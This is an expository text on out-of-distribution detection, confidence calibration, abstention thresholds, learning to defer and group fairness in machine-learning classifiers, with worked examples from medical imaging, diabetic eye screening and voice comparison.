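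OpenOOD, a public benchmark, treats one set of images as valid and others as out-of-distribution. It has two levels of difficulty: near inputs, which resemble the valid classes in meaning or appearance, and far inputs, which differ more (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). For a classifier of everyday objects, *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) gives unseen kinds of object as near examples and handwritten digits as far ones.

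Researchers usually report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid input gets a better score than a randomly chosen out-of-distribution one, so guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the error rate on one kind of input when the threshold is set to classify 95% of the other kind correctly. Papers differ on which kind the 95% refers to.

The table gives results from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which tests a method built on a model that links images with text. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes of photographs, and the two CIFAR sets contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes.

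| Valid images | Out-of-distribution images | Level | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO (objects outside the 1,000 classes) | Near | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | Far | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Far | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Far | 100% | 0% |

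Separating handwritten digits from photographs is essentially solved, but inputs that resemble valid ones remain hard to detect. Few hospitals could work with the FPR95 of 60.9% for the NINCO images. It means either that a check that accepts 95% of valid pictures also accepts 61% of the unfamiliar objects, or that a check that catches 95% of those objects wrongly flags 61% of valid pictures.

These figures may not apply to hospitals. Krumpl and colleagues report that methods which do well on everyday photographs often do markedly worse on medical and industrial images. Tuning a method on known out-of-distribution examples offers limited protection, because they found that the best settings depended on the examples chosen. They claim that their own method, PRISM, has the best average results across all three areas with the same settings throughout, but they made this comparison themselves.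 Their definition of out-of-distribution covers only classes that were absent from training. An X-ray altered by noise reduction still shows either a healthy or a collapsed lung, so a detector could do very well under that definition without having been tested on such an image.

### What the theory rules out

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether better methods could ever remove these failures. They used "probably approximately correct" learning theory, in which a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will very probably come as close as desired to the lowest achievable error. They derived a condition that detection must meet to be learnable and used it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings.

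If software that reads chest X-rays is approved for adults and trained only on adults, its detector may be unable to tell a tall fifteen-year-old from an eighteen-year-old, because their X-rays may look exactly alike. Accepting all such images would let through many patients who are too young in a hospital with many teenagers, while flagging them all would wrongly flag many patients in a hospital with many young adults. The best choice depends on the future mix of patients, which the developer can't learn from adult X-rays, however many there are.

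The theorems rule out a detector guaranteed to work on whatever may turn up in those settings, but not one that reliably separates knees from chests. Fang and colleagues say that some of the conditions behind their negative results may not hold in practice, and they offer theoretical support for some existing methods. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) turns several negative results into positive ones by letting the number of examples needed vary from case to case, rather than requiring one number that is enough in every case. However, a developer who does not know which case applies still cannot tell whether the training set is large enough.

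A buyer should be sceptical of a supplier who says a product detects "out-of-distribution inputs" in general. A claim that the product caught 99% of X-rays of other body parts and 70% of X-rays of children is more useful, because the buyer can compare those groups with the X-rays the hospital receives.

### How many alarms are true

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if invalid inputs are rare. Suppose a hospital submits 10,000 valid images and 100 invalid ones. The check wrongly flags 5% of the valid images and catches 80% of the invalid ones:

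- False alarms: 10,000 × 0.05 = 500
- True alarms: 100 × 0.80 = 80
- Share of alarms that are true: 80 / 580 = 13.8%

About six in seven alarms are false, and the check misses 20 invalid images. It is still useful because it reduces the share of invalid images among those that get an answer from 1% to 0.2% (20 in 9,520).

The next table keeps the detection rate at 80% and changes the other numbers.

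| Invalid images per 10,000 valid | Valid images wrongly flagged | Total alarms | True alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 508 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 5% | 580 | 80 | 13.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 180 | 80 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 1,300 | 800 | 62% |

Setting the threshold to pass 95% of valid inputs, as is usual, produces 500 false alarms however good the detector is. A detector that caught all 100 invalid images at that threshold would raise 600 alarms, of which 17% were true. Reducing the false alarms requires a more lenient threshold, which normally misses more invalid images.

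Whether 500 false alarms are tolerable depends on the burden each one creates. A radiologist who spends two minutes on each of the 580 flagged images needs about 19 hours, and she would have read many of them anyway. The burden is much greater when the specialist is in another town.

### Diabetic eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photos to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. Google Health had built a system that detected signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

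For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in eleven clinics. The developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

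The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for patients who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, particularly when they thought a rejected image showed no disease, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures. Slow internet connections made retakes worse. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* (2020) reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds. One nurse told MIT Technology Review that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

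The quality check worked as intended, but it was a mistake to make referral, which was expensive, the automatic response to a failure that was common and often harmless. The researchers changed this response during the study. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review ungradable images together with the patient's medical records, so that only patients who needed an appointment had to travel. The team also began holding workshops in which nurses, camera operators and specialists at future sites designed new ways of working with the system.

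In a later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), regional specialists re-read every image from 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists 84.8%. Image quality was still a problem, and a 2026 review in *Retinal Physician* reports that between 8% and 39% of the study's images were rejected. In a published comment on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) said that the system's advantage of judging more objectively which images are ungradable was "implied but unproven".

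Clinics in India using the same technology added better ways to retry. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye and, if all failed, used drops to widen the pupil. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,537 images from 45 sites. The system classed 947 (20.9%) as ungradable, while a panel of ophthalmologists rejected only 596 (13.1%). The ophthalmologists could therefore read at least 351 of the images the system rejected, more than a third. The system's rejection rate was about the same as in the first Thai clinics, although the comparison is rough because the patients and cameras differed.

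The system also rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60, but only 14.9% of those from younger patients. Brant and colleagues suggest that cloudy lenses and pupils that do not widen fully may be responsible, but they did not collect the images needed to confirm this. If they are right, better lighting and more training for nurses will not solve the whole problem.

Conditions at the clinic also matter. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) describes a programme that used a different AI system, with one camera model and identical lighting throughout, and lost 4 of 1,996 images. By contrast, *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a study in which the AI rejected 36% of images and the ophthalmologist rejected 16%.

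Published accuracy figures often leave out these rejections. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review that found about 30 studies of AI eye screening that excluded ungradable images from their results. Brant and colleagues report the rejections, but their main result, that the system identifies 97% of severe cases, also applies only to gradable images. If 100 patients have severe disease and the system rejects images from 21 of them, it identifies about 77 of the patients, and the 21 get a diagnosis only if they attend another appointment. A clinic comparing products needs the rejection rate as well as the accuracy, preferably for its own patients and cameras.

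Brant and colleagues say that the developers set the quality threshold high to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could in principle choose its own. A hospital with an ophthalmologist on site can easily keep it high. A rural clinic might reasonably lower it if a specialist reviews the borderline images remotely, but it would first have to measure how many more cases the system would miss on the poorer images.

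## Scoring confidence and choosing when to withhold an answer

An X-ray can pass every input check and still leave the diagnosis in doubt. The software therefore needs a confidence score, and the developer needs to set a minimum score for showing the radiologist an answer. The right minimum depends on the consequences of errors and referrals, and it works only if the score is a reliable estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

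A classifier's confidence score is usually its highest class probability. A system that compares two voices produces a similarity score, which the developer has to convert to a probability using test pairs already known to come from the same speaker or from different speakers. If 80% of the test pairs with a similarity near 75 come from the same speaker, a similarity of 75 means an 80% probability that the speakers are the same. A classifier's probabilities need checking too. Training raises the probability of the right label on the training images, and a large network can keep raising it after its accuracy on new images has stopped improving, which makes it overconfident.

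### Ambiguity in the case, ignorance in the model

Sometimes a skin fold on an X-ray looks exactly like the edge of a collapsed lung, and no amount of training data would settle the diagnosis. Researchers call this ambiguity aleatoric uncertainty. Another X-ray may show a chest deformity that appeared in only three training images. Researchers call the resulting uncertainty epistemic, and more images of the deformity would reduce it.

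An ambiguous image calls for another view or a CT scan, because a radiologist who looks at the same image may do no better than the software, but a rare deformity should go to a radiologist who has seen it before.

Developers often try to separate the two with an ensemble, which is a group of models trained for the same task from different starting points or on different samples of the data. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the two extreme patterns. If every model is undecided, the case is ambiguous. If each model is sure but they contradict one another, the models lack knowledge. The usual calculation uses entropy, *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even chance:

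entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the models + disagreement

| Six models' probabilities of a collapsed lung | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy of the models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six give 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Three give 99%, three give 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

An operator who sees only the average gets 50% both times.

In practice, disagreement between models does not separate ignorance from ambiguity so cleanly. Models must differ in order to disagree, and *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that five diverse prediction heads (output stages on a shared network) gave a better signal than fifteen identical ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that measured ignorance can vanish as networks get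 larger. A blurred image is a standard example of ambiguity, but *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) points out that it may also differ from the training images, and the models may then disagree about it. The formula also depends on how the developer treats the ensemble. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that the disagreement term appears if the ensemble is treated as several candidates, one of which will be used, and disappears if the averaged prediction is treated as a single model.

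An ensemble can also be wrong unanimously. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, split the expected squared error of a numerical prediction into three parts:

expected error = noise + spread of the plausible answers + (average plausible answer − prediction)²

Suppose software predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for 13 days, while the data suggest an average of 10 days, with a variance of 1 around that average. If noise adds a variance of 4, the expected squared error is 4 + 1 + (13 − 10)² = 14. If all the models in the ensemble predict about 13 days, their disagreement is close to zero and does not reflect the 9 from their shared bias.

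To find out how common this is, Wizgall and colleagues paired real inputs from 13 datasets with artificial outcomes, so they knew the true uncertainty. Most of the 17 methods they tested followed the spread more closely than the full error and missed the bias. They tested only numerical predictions, and they say the field has no agreed definition of the two kinds of uncertainty. A hospital can reasonably refer a case when the models disagree, but it should not treat their agreement as proof that the answer is right.

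### Calibration and how to measure it

Whatever produces the score, the developer can compare it with results. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the test answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *n*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

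| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 74% | 6 points |
| 60% | 200 | 58% | 2 points |

Here the ECE is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.7 points, or 0.047.

This software is overconfident in every bin, which temperature scaling can often correct. The developer divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before converting them into probabilities:

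*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

In the earlier example with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability from 67% to 51%. The developer picks the *T* that makes the correct labels in a held-back set most probable. The most likely label stays the same, so accuracy does too. With only two labels, the ranking of cases by confidence also stays the same, so software that withholds the least certain 10% of cases will withhold the same ones as before. Scaling can change which cases are withheld when the threshold is a probability, such as 99%.

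A well-calibrated score can still be useless for deciding when to abstain. If 8% of online comments are toxic, a classifier that labels every comment harmless with 92% confidence has an expected calibration error of zero, but because every comment gets the same score, the score can't be used to identify which answers are likely to be wrong.

### Calibrated on average, wrong for a group

Confidence scores can match accuracy overall but be wrong for particular groups, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose software gives one answer for each of 1,000 patients, all at 80% confidence, and 800 are right. If 900 of the patients are adults under 80 and the software is right for 738 of them (82%), it is right for only 62 of the 100 older patients.

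Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found that a classifier of toxic comments was very well calibrated overall but much less so for comments that mentioned certain identity groups. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.013 on 20,000 test comments. The error was 0.010 for comments that mentioned no identity group, but 0.087 for those that mentioned white people, 0.096 for gay people and 0.144 for Jewish people. Temperature scaling made no difference, because the best *T* for the whole set was already 1. The method applies the same *T* to every comment, so it cannot correct confidence scores for one group without changing them for the others.

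Sampling noise inflates some of these figures. The test set had only 83 comments that mentioned Jewish people, and Surana sorted them into up to 15 bins. When a bin has only a few comments, its accuracy will differ from its confidence by chance, and the ECE counts differences in either direction as error. The figures for larger groups are more reliable. The ECE was 0.039 for the 566 comments that mentioned women, about four times the ECE for comments that mentioned no identity.

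### Why 99% can become 9%

Calibration also fails when the mix of cases changes. A developer tests a voice comparison system on a set in which half of the pairs come from the same speaker, and finds that a certain score means a 99% chance of a match. The police then use the system to search a large collection of recordings, where one pair in 1,000 is a match.

In the test, matching and non-matching pairs were equally common, so a matching pair must be 99 times as likely as a non-matching pair to get this score. (Forensic scientists call this factor a likelihood ratio.) Multiplying the odds before the comparison by the factor gives the odds after it:

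(1 / 999) × 99 = 0.099, which is a probability of about 9%

Suppose 9.9% of matching pairs and 0.1% of non-matching pairs get a particular score. If 1,000 of a million pairs match, 99 matching pairs and 999 non-matching pairs will get that score. Only 99 of the 1,098 pairs with the score, or about 9%, are matches.

| Share of pairs that match | What the same score means |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
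| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The system still compares voices as well as it did before. If the police know roughly how many pairs match, they can correct the probability with the same formula. To be 99% sure of a match in the large collection, they would need a score that meant 99.999% in the test. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction. It leaves a two-way probability of 50% at 50% whatever *T* is, but in the collection that score should mean 0.1%.

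The formula assumes that matching and non-matching pairs each still score as they did in the test. If the new recordings are also noisier, that assumption fails and the developer has to recalibrate the score on noisy pairs with known answers.

### When a referral is worth its cost

Once the probability is sound, choosing a threshold is a matter of comparing costs. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and a referral costs *c*. If the most likely label has probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. The cheaper choice is therefore:

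- answer if 1 − *p* < *c*
- refer if 1 − *p* > *c*

Under Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow formalised in 1970 (Doku, 2026, *The Confidence Gate Theorem*), software should answer only when its chance of error is below *c*, the harm of a referral divided by the harm of an error. If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, *c* is 0.1 and the software should answer when it is more than 90% sure. With two labels, the chance of error never exceeds 50%, so a referral more than half as bad as an error is never worthwhile. The rule withholds answers on cases near the border between two labels, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls ambiguity rejection. It distinguishes this from novelty rejection, which withholds answers on inputs unlike the training data.

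Errors rarely cost the same in both directions. Suppose the police compare a suspect's voice with a recorded threat. A false match, which could put an innocent person in prison, costs 100. A false non-match costs 5 because other evidence may still identify the speaker. Referral to an examiner costs 1. With *p* as the probability that the voices match, the average costs are:

- declare a match: 100 × (1 − *p*)
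- declare a non-match: 5 × *p*
- refer: 1

Declaring a match has a lower expected loss than referral if 100 × (1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* is above 0.99. Declaring a non-match has a lower expected loss than referral if 5 × *p* < 1, which means *p* is below 0.20. The system refers cases with *p* from 0.20 to 0.99.

| Probability of a match | Cost of "match" | Cost of "non-match" | Cost of referral | Cheapest |
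|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 0.25 | 1 | Non-match |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | Refer |
| 95% | 5 | 4.75 | 1 | Refer |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Match |

Without referral, the system would have to switch from non-match to match at about 95%, where either answer has an expected loss of about 4.8. Referral is therefore worthwhile in at least some cases if its expected loss is below 4.8.

With these thresholds, a calibration error can cause a large loss. Suppose the developer calibrated the score on a set in which half the pairs match. A score of 99.5% is above the upper threshold, so the system declares a match. But in a collection where one pair in 1,000 matches, a pair with that score has only a 17% probability of matching, which is below the lower threshold. The system should have declared a non-match, and the average loss from declaring a match is 83 instead of the expected 0.5.

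### Setting a no-decision range

The referral zone between 0.20 and 0.99 is a no-decision range like the one Phillips and Przybocki proposed for speaker recognition in their 2020 NIST paper. They gave no method for choosing the ends of the range, but a developer can use Chow's rule to set them by finding the similarity scores at which 20% and 99% of pairs match. The system then gives no decision for scores between those two.

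Recording quality affects how wide the no-decision range is. Similarity carries less information in a short recording, so it takes a higher similarity to reach 99% and a lower one to fall to 20%. A developer who calibrates short and long recordings separately will therefore get a wider range for the short ones. Separate calibration doesn't work for callers who yell if the developer has no test pairs with yelling, because nobody knows what the similarity means for those recordings. The system should refuse them before comparing them.

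Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, start from a fixed budget for review and derive the two thresholds from it. If both errors count equally, a review prevents an error with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*), so a team that can review 50 cases a day should take the 50 closest to 50%. They mention unequal costs but do not work them out. With the costs of 100 and 5, a review saves the smaller of 100 × (1 − *p*) and 5 × *p*, which is greatest at about 95%, so the cases closest to 50% would be the wrong ones to review.

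Muric and Minton also assume perfect reviewers. Suppose instead that the examiner wrongly declares a match for 1% of non-matching pairs and misses 10% of matching ones. The expected cost of referral is then 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.01 × 100 + *p* × 0.10 × 5, or 2 − 0.5*p*. The referral zone shrinks from 0.20–0.99 to about 0.36–0.985 because referral helps less when the examiner also makes mistakes.

The weights assigned to wrong and withheld answers are judgements about harm. A developer cannot derive them from data, and a police force and a bank will choose different weights for the same software.

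### Coverage and selective risk

An organisation also has to know how much work a threshold leaves for its staff. For a confidence score *s*(*x*) and a threshold τ:

- coverage = P(*s*(*x*) ≥ τ), the share of cases the system answers
- selective risk = P(wrong | *s*(*x*) ≥ τ), the error rate among those answers

Developers often choose a target coverage first and then estimate the threshold that produces it after training, as *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes. Surana's results for toxic comments show what developers get in return. The last two columns are derived from the first two.

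| Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers per 10,000 comments | Errors among the last 1,000 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 535 | – |
| 90% | 2.41% | 217 | 318 |
| 80% | 1.26% | 101 | 116 |
| 70% | 0.75% | 53 | 48 |

The first 1,000 referrals are well worth making, since the system would have got almost a third of those comments wrong. In the third 1,000, a moderator reads about 21 comments to prevent one error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the harm from an error compares with the moderator's time.

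Abstention can help a weak model much less. Doku, of the company Haske Labs, tested a system that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to 12 care pathways and was right 34.8% of the time. A confidence threshold of 0.6 raised accuracy to 86.4%, but the system then answered for only 8% of stays. At a threshold of 0.95, accuracy was 98.6%, but on only 0.9% of stays, or about 90. In a sample that small, a system with a true error rate of 5% would do at least this well in about one test in seventeen.

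Raising the confidence threshold can make the answers worse. Doku proves that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if the answers withheld at each step are, on average, no more accurate than those that remain. He shows this condition failing in a system that learned from early film ratings and predicted later ones. Its confidence score was based on how many ratings it had for each user and film. Withholding the least certain 10% of predictions cut the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 points, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than answering everything. A long history of ratings is little help in predicting the ratings of a viewer whose taste has changed. Measuring confidence by the disagreement among five models worked better, and withholding 25% on that basis cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

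A developer can look for this failure by sorting held-back cases into confidence bands and checking that accuracy rises with each band. The cases should be recent, because the failure came from change over time. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists five possible reasons why abstention works poorly, only some of which involve the threshold: noise in the cases, a model too simple for the task, a score that ranks cases badly, too little data, and a change in conditions during use.

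### What the guarantees promise

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. In selective classification, the developer sets a maximum error rate for the answers and uses labelled cases to find a threshold that meets it with a chosen level of confidence.

Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% sure that at most 2% of answers are wrong. At one confidence threshold, the software answers 1,000 of the labelled cases. If its true error rate were 2%, it would make 20 errors on average, and the chance of it making 12 or fewer would be below 5%. The threshold therefore passes if the software makes at most 12 errors. If the hospital tries ten thresholds and picks the best, one could pass by luck. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the ten lowers the limit for this threshold to 9 errors.

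The guarantee covers the average error rate over all answers, so the rate for elderly patients may be far above 2%. The software could also meet it while answering few cases, and the guarantee applies only if future patients come from the same population as the labelled ones.

Conformal prediction, which produced the label sets for the Telegram classifier described earlier, guarantees instead that a set will contain the right label at a chosen rate, say 90%. The procedure has three steps:

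1. The developer takes 99 labelled X-rays that the software did not train on and records, for each, 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the right label.
2. The developer sorts these 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new X-ray, the software lists every label for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.70, which means every label with at least 30%.

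If the software gives the three possible labels for an X-ray probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, it assigns only the most likely label. If the probabilities are 45%, 40% and 15%, it assigns the two most likely labels and can refer the X-ray.

The guarantee works because the new X-ray's number is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 numbers. It has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90, in which case the set contains the right label. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, although a poor model will return longer sets.

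The argument depends on the 100 X-rays being exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have arrived in any order. If the hospital buys a new machine after calibration, the new X-ray is no longer interchangeable with the old ones. The Telegram classifier lost its guarantee this way when the news changed. Doku cites methods that adjust the cutoff as conditions change, but he argues that recalibrating a cutoff does not help if the score measures the wrong kind of uncertainty.

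It is easy to misread the 90%. Suppose the software returns one label for 600 of 1,000 patients and longer sets for 400. If the longer sets always contain the right label, all 100 permitted errors can fall on the 600 patients with a single label, whose error rate is then 16.7%. An operator who acts on the single labels and refers the rest does not get 90% accuracy from the guarantee. ("Coverage" in this field also means the share of sets that contain the right label, rather than the share of cases answered.)

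### Learning to defer

All these methods look only at the system's uncertainty. Learning to defer also estimates how likely the human is to be right.

| | Software is right | Radiologist is right | Threshold of 80% | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 70% | 60% | Refer | Answer |
| Rare deformity | 90% | 99% | Answer | Refer |

The threshold leads to the worse choice in both cases. To build a system that makes the better one, the developer needs radiologists' own readings of many of the training images, along with the correct diagnoses. The developer can then train one model both to diagnose and to choose who decides, or add a rule for choosing who decides to an existing classifier. Muric and Minton report that Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that, even for simple linear models, no efficient method can be expected to find the best combination of classifier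 and rule in every case.

With several experts, the system can also choose which one to consult. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested this on small photographs with three experts built from real people's labels. The researchers added errors so that each expert was reliable on only four of the ten kinds of object. The comparison method used the classifier if its confidence was at least 50% and otherwise picked an available expert at random. The learned method chose substantially more accurate experts. The experiment favoured the learned method because the experts' strengths were more sharply divided than those of real radiologists, but it shows that a confidence threshold alone cannot identify the best expert for a case.

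The system's drawback is its dependence on records of particular people. When a hospital hires a new radiologist, the system has no readings from her. Radiologists also improve with practice and tire during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies this problem. A plain threshold keeps working when the rota changes, even if it works less well.

Under a different arrangement, the human makes every decision and uses the software's probability as advice. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, cite an earlier proof that calibration is not enough here, even for a perfectly rational expert who trusts higher scores more. Consider a doctor who talks to the patients and forms a strong or weak suspicion of disease:

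| Software's probability | Ill, if suspicion is strong | Ill, if suspicion is weak | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 80% | 75% | 85% | 80% |

If each cell contains the same number of patients, the software is perfectly calibrated. But among patients the doctor strongly suspects have the disease, a higher score means a lower chance of it. A doctor who treats patients with at least an 80% chance of disease should therefore treat strongly suspected patients who score 60% but not those who score 80%. A doctor would not expect this from the scores alone. Corvelo Benz and colleagues call the software and the expert aligned if the chance of disease never falls when both become more confident of it, and they prove that alignment makes good decisions easier to learn.

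### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

Abstention usually raises average accuracy, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can do little for some groups or even lower their accuracy. In one of the paper's five datasets, a classifier looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead. It then confidently reports "no fluid" for a patient who has fluid but no tube. A confidence threshold does not catch these errors, which matter most because the patients may be undiagnosed and untreated.

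In every dataset, average accuracy rose as the classifier answered fewer cases. For the group with the lowest accuracy at the start, the results varied:

- In judging whether one sentence implies another, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell to half, but the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%. The gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.
- On the chest X-rays, online comments and pictures of birds, accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
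- In classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell as the classifier answered fewer cases.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the confidence of a right answer and minus the confidence of a wrong one. With a threshold of τ, the system is right on cases with a margin of at least τ, wrong on those at −τ or below, and silent in between:

accuracy = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

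Two hypothetical groups have margins that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for the first group and −0.5 for the second. If the system answers everything, it is right for 84% of the first group and 31% of the second. If it withholds answers below a confidence threshold of 1, accuracy on the remaining answers rises to 96% in the first group but falls to 18% in the second, because most of the second group's confident answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetrical curves, including this one, abstention raises accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and lowers it for one that starts below.

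The accuracy gap between groups can grow even if the worst-performing group starts above 50%. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions across groups at random. The real classifiers were substantially less accurate on the worst-performing group.

### What later work offers in reply

Jones and colleagues' remedy was group DRO, a training method that reduces the error of the worst-off group instead of the average error. Models trained this way had similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, and accuracy for the worst-off group rose as the models abstained more often. The method requires a group label for each training example, which a hospital may not have recorded.

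Surana tried group DRO on the same collection of online comments and got the opposite result. The gaps in calibration between groups disappeared only because the scores became poor for every group, and the error rate rose as the classifier withheld more answers. Surana used a different network and different groups, so both findings can be right. A developer who uses group DRO therefore has to check that abstention still works.

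With ordinary training, abstention narrowed most of the error-rate gaps that Surana measured. When the classifier answered 80% of comments, its error rate for comments mentioning Muslims was less than one percentage point above its rate for comments mentioning no group, down from 9.3 points. For comments mentioning white people, the gap fell only from 19.9 points to 13.5, because the classifier was confident in many of its wrong answers. Giving each group its own threshold for calling a comment toxic hardly changed the gap for white people and widened the gap for Muslims.

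Another way to reduce differences in coverage between groups is to change the confidence score. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that match images with text, using one threshold for all groups and a target coverage (the share of images answered) of 80%. On pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, when confidence was measured as the difference between the two highest raw scores, the group with the fewest answers had coverage 13 to 22 percentage points below the average, because a background that suits the bird increases that difference. Using only the highest raw score cut the gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

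The same change failed on photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, where it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. Sahoo and colleagues also compared each score with a baseline that mixes in random numbers. Random abstention treats all groups alike but does not identify errors, so a fairer score should at least beat this baseline. The highest raw score failed to beat it for one of the three models.

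*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper on Bayesian approaches (*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*), describes methods that balance abstention across groups directly.

It objects that they usually check only broad groups, such as men and women, and can overlook smaller ones, such as elderly women. It proposes abstaining only where the evidence rules out every consistent answer, so that a group does not lose answers merely because it is small.

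No method can equalise every measure of fairness between groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score applied to two groups, where 50% of people in the first and 30% in the second have the condition. At a threshold of 50%, the system wrongly flags 26.7% of the unaffected people in the first group and 9.3% in the second. It misses 28.2% of the affected people in the first group and 52.6% in the second. Separate thresholds can equalise the error rates, but the system then treats people with the same score differently depending on their group.

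Whether unequal coverage harms a group depends on what referral involves. If a specialist looks at the X-ray the same day, the group with more referrals may get better care. If patients have to travel to another town, as they did in the Thai eye clinics, that group bears most of the burden. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve. A bank could do this by referring loan applicants from a poor district to a review that takes months. Coverage and selective risk for each group would not expose this practice, since the bank's automatic answers might be accurate for everyone. An auditor would also need to know how long the referred applicants waited and how many got a loan.

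## Explaining why an answer is uncertain or withheld

Suppose a bank's software refers a loan application to a human reviewer. The applicant cannot do anything with the number if the bank tells her only that the software was 62% sure. But if it tells her that it has no proof of her income for March, she can send the payslip, or object that she sent it last week. The reviewer also saves time because he knows what to look for.

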